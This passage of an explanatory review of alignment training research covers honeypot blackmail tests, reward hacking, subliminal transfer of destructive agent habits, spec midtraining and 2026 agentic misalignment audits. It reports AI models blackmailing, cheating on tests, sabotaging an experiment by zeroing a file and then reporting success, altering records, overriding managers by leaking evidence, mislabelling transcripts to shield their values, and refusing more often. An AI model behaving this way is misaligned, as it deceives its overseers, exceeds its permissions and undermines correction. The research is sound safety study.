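| Honeypot scenarios, assistant declines, 30 million tokens | 15% |
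| The same kind of scenarios with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same with about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice without the final rewriting step | 19% |

(The study's introduction gives the rate after training on advice as zero, but its later comparisons imply about 1%.)

Training on advice also carried over better to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues ran an automated audit that checks for many kinds of misconduct, and none of the training sets resembled it. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, whereas training on honeypot scenarios alone had not reduced misconduct in such audits. Training on scenarios close to the test can therefore be risky, because it removes the symptom the test was designed to detect but leaves the underlying problem.

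Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations far from the training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the honeypots. The two models differ in other ways too, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

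The last row of the table complicates the claim that reasons matter more than actions. In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, only slightly lower than with no training. Advice about dilemmas is evidently not enough if the advice is mediocre. A rewrite can change the recommendation and the tone as well as the reasons, so this experiment can't separate their effects. The honeypot comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the reasons because the assistant declined in both sets, although the added instruction may also have changed what it did instead.

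### Why the old training did not carry over

Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's earlier training had accidentally rewarded blackmail, and concluded that the problem was mostly a gap in what the training covered. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models used ordinary chats without tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model relied on what it had learned from pretraining data, in which stories about an AI facing shutdown often end badly. In one honeypot, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied only to the character called Claude.

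If this is right, changing what the model expects of AI characters should help, even without examples of the right action. The researchers trained a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on stories, none involving blackmail, in which an AI behaves well. With a large, carefully built collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

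Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is plausible but incomplete. They don't know why the model learns the constitution better from documents than from chats, or which features of the stories matter. Many of the stories show an AI with good "mental health", such as one that sets boundaries and stays calm in difficult conversations, but any story about a kind AI might work just as well.

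### Honest answers that teach cheating

If a model learns from the reasoning in its demonstrations, bad reasoning could do harm even when it leads to a good action. Researchers tested this in 2025 with programming problems. Each problem came with several test cases, one of them wrong, so a program could pass them all only by making an exception for the wrong one. The researchers counted such exceptions as cheating.

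They instructed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pass the tests even if it had to make exceptions, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. They then sampled ten answers to each problem, picked honest ones, and removed any remaining answers that cheated. They deleted the instruction and trained GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers, including the reasoning before each one.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than the original, and nearly as often as a model trained only on cheating answers with the instruction left in. One reader objected that this comparison makes the second model look better than it is, because a model trained with the instruction may learn to cheat only when told to. Training on honest answers with the instruction left in reduced cheating.

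With unlimited data, a policy cloned from examples without cheating should in theory never cheat, but this dataset had only 146 examples. With so few, training may change the model's reasoning more than its actions. Suppose a model reasons about passing the tests in 10% of its answers and cheats in half of those, for a total of 5%. If training raises the first figure to 50% and lowers the second to 20%, the total doubles to 10%. A model that starts at 80% and one half cheats 40% of the time, and training it to the same 50% and 20% would lower that total to 10%.

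The results on other models fit this account. Training on the same honest answers increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training. In every model, though, training without the instruction led to more cheating than training with it.

Several readers questioned how surprising the result was, since suspicious reasoning remained in the data. Half of the honest answers mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test case was wrong. In one example, the model considers adding an exception for a wrong test and then writes an honest program. The researchers replied that most of the reasoning looked innocent. In a random sample of ten answers, they judged two as suspicious as their worst examples and one borderline.

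Another objection was that the judge model might have missed some cheating. The dataset was small enough for the researchers to check by hand, and they removed two or three cheats the judge had passed. A third objection was that filtering might have favoured problems on which cheating is unnatural. The researchers answered that with ten attempts per problem, they could often find an honest answer even where cheating was common. They agreed that training on the answers without the reasoning would be a valuable test, but had not run it. They also doubted that this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today.

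The procedure is almost the same as the one that worked for Anthropic. In both cases, researchers used an instruction to shape the reasoning, kept only the good actions, and deleted the instruction before training. The trained model took on the attitude the instruction encouraged, ethical in one case and fixated on the tests in the other. Kutasov and colleagues also tried the reverse, placing an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved responses during training, which lowered misconduct further.

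Models that learn to cheat can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues recount Anthropic's November 2025 finding that models began trying to sabotage safety research at about the same point as they learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's researchers also found that training on such a model's episodes could pass on misalignment even after they had filtered out the cheating. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed more generally that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model trained on it.

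### Traits that pass through harmless-looking trajectories

A careful reader can spot suspicious reasoning, but in subliminal learning a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In the best-known example, a "teacher" model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

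In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) looked for the same effect in agents. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as recording test results. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns such as "remove", "wipe" or "clean". They trained a student on the remaining plans, then gave it ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete the file or do something reversible.

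Two control groups had different teachers. One teacher had learned random harmless tasks, and the other had learned the same tasks as the destructive teacher but with reversible actions. The table gives the results for students with 8 billion parameters, first for a written plan and then in a simulation where the student could look around before acting:

| Student | Destructive first choice, plan | Destructive first choice, simulation | Simulations that ended in destruction |
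|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Teacher with random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Teacher with reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Destructive teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The first column overstates the transfer, because even the student of the harmless random-task teacher chose destruction in 16.4% of its plans. It had probably learned from short, decisive plans to commit to an action at once. In the simulation, the controls stayed close to the original model while the destructive teacher's student did not, which is much better evidence that the student learned something specific to its teacher.

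A second language model audited 1,200 plans and found only one suspicious, and removing it did not reduce the effect. But the filter's choice of which plans to remove might itself have carried the signal. The filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans, depending on the training run, and almost none of the controls' plans. The remaining tasks were therefore an unusual selection, which an auditor reading one plan at a time can't detect. Filtering can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in larger models whose filters removed little.

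The size of the effect is uncertain, since three training runs of the main experiment gave destructive choices in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of plans. The students nearly always complied when a task explicitly forbade destruction, so the trait appeared mainly where the instructions did not rule it out.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect less transfer elsewhere. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by keeping the network's original weights fixed and training a small set of added ones. In the paper's experiments with open models, students picked up their teachers' animal preferences only with a suitable number of added weights, and did not when the whole network was trained. The prompt also mattered. One student named the wolf in up to 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training,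 but in only 13% without a system prompt, close to the original 9%.

Dang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, and their main experiment listed the same tools in the training and test prompts. Both choices favour transfer. In a smaller experiment with shell commands, the tool lists differed between training and testing, but four of five students still showed more of the teacher's habit than the original model did. Repeating the main experiment with full fine-tuning would show whether the habit also transfers when developers train the whole network.

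### Explaining the rule before showing examples

A developer can also try to teach a model how to interpret the demonstrations before training on them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trains the model on synthetic documents about its model spec, a description of how it should behave and why.

The demonstrations in the first experiment were chats in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. One model was trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by attachment to America. Both were then trained on the same chats. Afterwards, the first model favoured affordable art and transport,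 and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

The car company could not do this, because a policy that maps camera images to steering angles has no input for explanations. There is no way to tell it that the recorded drivers brake because the light is yellow and not because they know the junction.

Li and colleagues then tested the method on agents that discover they may soon be replaced and could prevent it by leaking data or endangering an employee. The demonstrations were simple one-question conversations, far from this situation. The table compares the method with fine-tuning on conversations that include written reasoning:

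| Model | Misconduct before | Conversations with reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Combining the documents and the conversations worked far better than using either alone. The documents also reduced the number of conversations needed by a factor of 10 to 60. But with up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B approached zero misconduct without any documents, so a developer with plenty of good demonstrations may gain little from adding documents.

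Li and colleagues also compared reasons with rules more carefully than Anthropic's advice experiment did. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third added detailed sub-rules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misconduct, but explanations worked better against one failure, in which a model misuses a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with sub-rules. Explanations therefore seem to have a benefit beyond adding detail.

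### Two per cent of contrary examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that such lessons can be fragile. Their models assign ships to trade routes in an invented world, either by following a charter of seven rules or by maximising profit. One model trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

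The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so an interview would not have revealed the change in its behaviour.

Three of the four model judges compared earlier would let through errors of this size, leaving more than 2% of unsafe trajectories in the filtered data. However, the experiment is a harsh test because the other 98% of the examples gave the model no reason to prefer the charter to profit. A company's careful journeys, in contrast, would include many in which the driver gives up time for safety. When Baines and colleagues made 10% of the examples favour the charter and 10% favour profit, the documents' effect still weakened.

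They also demonstrated only five of the seven rules, this time with examples that clearly favoured the charter. The model learned those five whether or not it had read about them. For the two rules not demonstrated in training, reading about them raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain was smaller when the documents described these two rules without showing anyone following them. So the models learned something from description alone, but not enough to rely on.

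The invented setting keeps models' prior knowledge from affecting the results, but the experiment may therefore underestimate how well safe behaviour carries over. Arguments against blackmail are common in ordinary text, so documents about honesty may reinforce more of what a model already knows than documents about fictional shipping rules do.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a failure closer to real misconduct. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents meant to stop cheating from spreading into other bad behaviour, and tests suggested that the model had absorbed the message. When reinforcement learning then rewarded cheating, the other bad behaviour increased anyway. "Inoculation prompting" did prevent the spread. This method instructs the model to misbehave during training so that it is less likely to misbehave without the instruction. Kutasov and colleagues had likewise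 said that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

### A comparison with reinforcement learning

Good behaviour can also spread widely from narrow training, at least in reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues, at OpenAI, replaced 5% of a model's usual training with realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. The model did better than an otherwise similar one on 44 of 53 tests that they had not trained it for, and significantly worse on 3.

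A stricter experiment used only conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. On impossible programming tasks that tempt a model to cheat, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where higher is better. As with the rewritten advice, the improvement depended on the standard that the responses had to meet, not on the subject of the conversations alone. Rewarding general helpfulness on the broader set of conversations led to no significant improvement on the ten tests checked.

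Part of the gain came from the new model refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. When neither model refused, the new one still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals don't explain the whole gain. Tests on different subjects may also measure some of the same traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that a test of cheating in code and a test of deception may both depend on honesty, which the training rewarded directly.

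### Failures found in the summer of 2026

Anthropic has applied the methods of Kutasov and colleagues to every released Claude model since Opus 4.5, and these models pass the original blackmail test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in models from six companies. They searched for scenarios that would produce misconduct and refined them against particular models, so their rates don't show how often misconduct happens in ordinary use and can't be used to rank the companies. They ran each agent scenario 20 times per model.

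In one scenario, a founder who is closing his company asks an agent to tidy the accounts, which include a suspicious payment of $35,000 to himself. GPT-5.5 altered company records in 13 of 20 runs and DeepSeek V4 in all 20. Claude Opus 4.8 did so once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. In some runs, agents made the opposite mistake of intervening against the founder. GPT-5.5 once worked out that he was committing fraud and warned the investors from his laptop, although he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues argue that it should have refused to help further, since an agent that is wrong about its user's guilt could do serious and irreversible damage.

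In another scenario, an agent was asked to run an experiment that would stop an AI model from reporting on its own inner states. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced a data file with zeros so that the experiment had no effect, then reported a successful run. Most of the other models never interfered secretly, but many interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 runs and told the team.

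Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the new methods, defied its managers while working on a simulated safety team. It discovered that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result and raised this properly with the managers, who told it to drop the matter. After the launch, it tried to email outside auditors. When the system blocked the email, it gave a nervous junior employee the evidence, set out her options and drafted a message for her to post to researchers at other companies. It also told her repeatedly that she didn't have to act.

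In cases like these, the model acts without permission, for a reason that many people would accept. Teaching a model ethical reasons may make it less willing to help with fraud, but it could also make it more willing to override people it disagrees with. Lynch and colleagues did not compare models with and without this training, so we can't tell from these scenarios whether it had either effect. Kutasov and colleagues' constitution-based training was meant to prevent such overreach, since under the constitution Claude should prefer raising concerns or declining over drastic action.

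The same conflict can also corrupt the scores. Lynch and colleagues asked model judges to label 18 transcripts as "compliant" or "non-compliant". Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds in every transcript, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the researchers told the judges that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would help train future models not to behave that way, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 86%. When they said instead that the "compliant" label would have this effect, the error rates fell to 3% and 17%. GPT-5.5 was wrong 11% of the time under the first condition, even though the transcripts featured values that Claude models are especially likely to defend.

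A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 7%, but the model then gave no usable label in 76% of cases, mostly because it refused. Claude Opus 4.8 followed the stricter definition and was right 92% of the time. Giving judges an explicit option to decline also helped, but under the original definition several Claude judges still chose wrong labels, in up to 27% of cases for Sonnet 4.6. A developer who measures a judge's accuracy without mentioning what the labels are for may therefore get a very different error rate after telling the judge that the labels will train another model.
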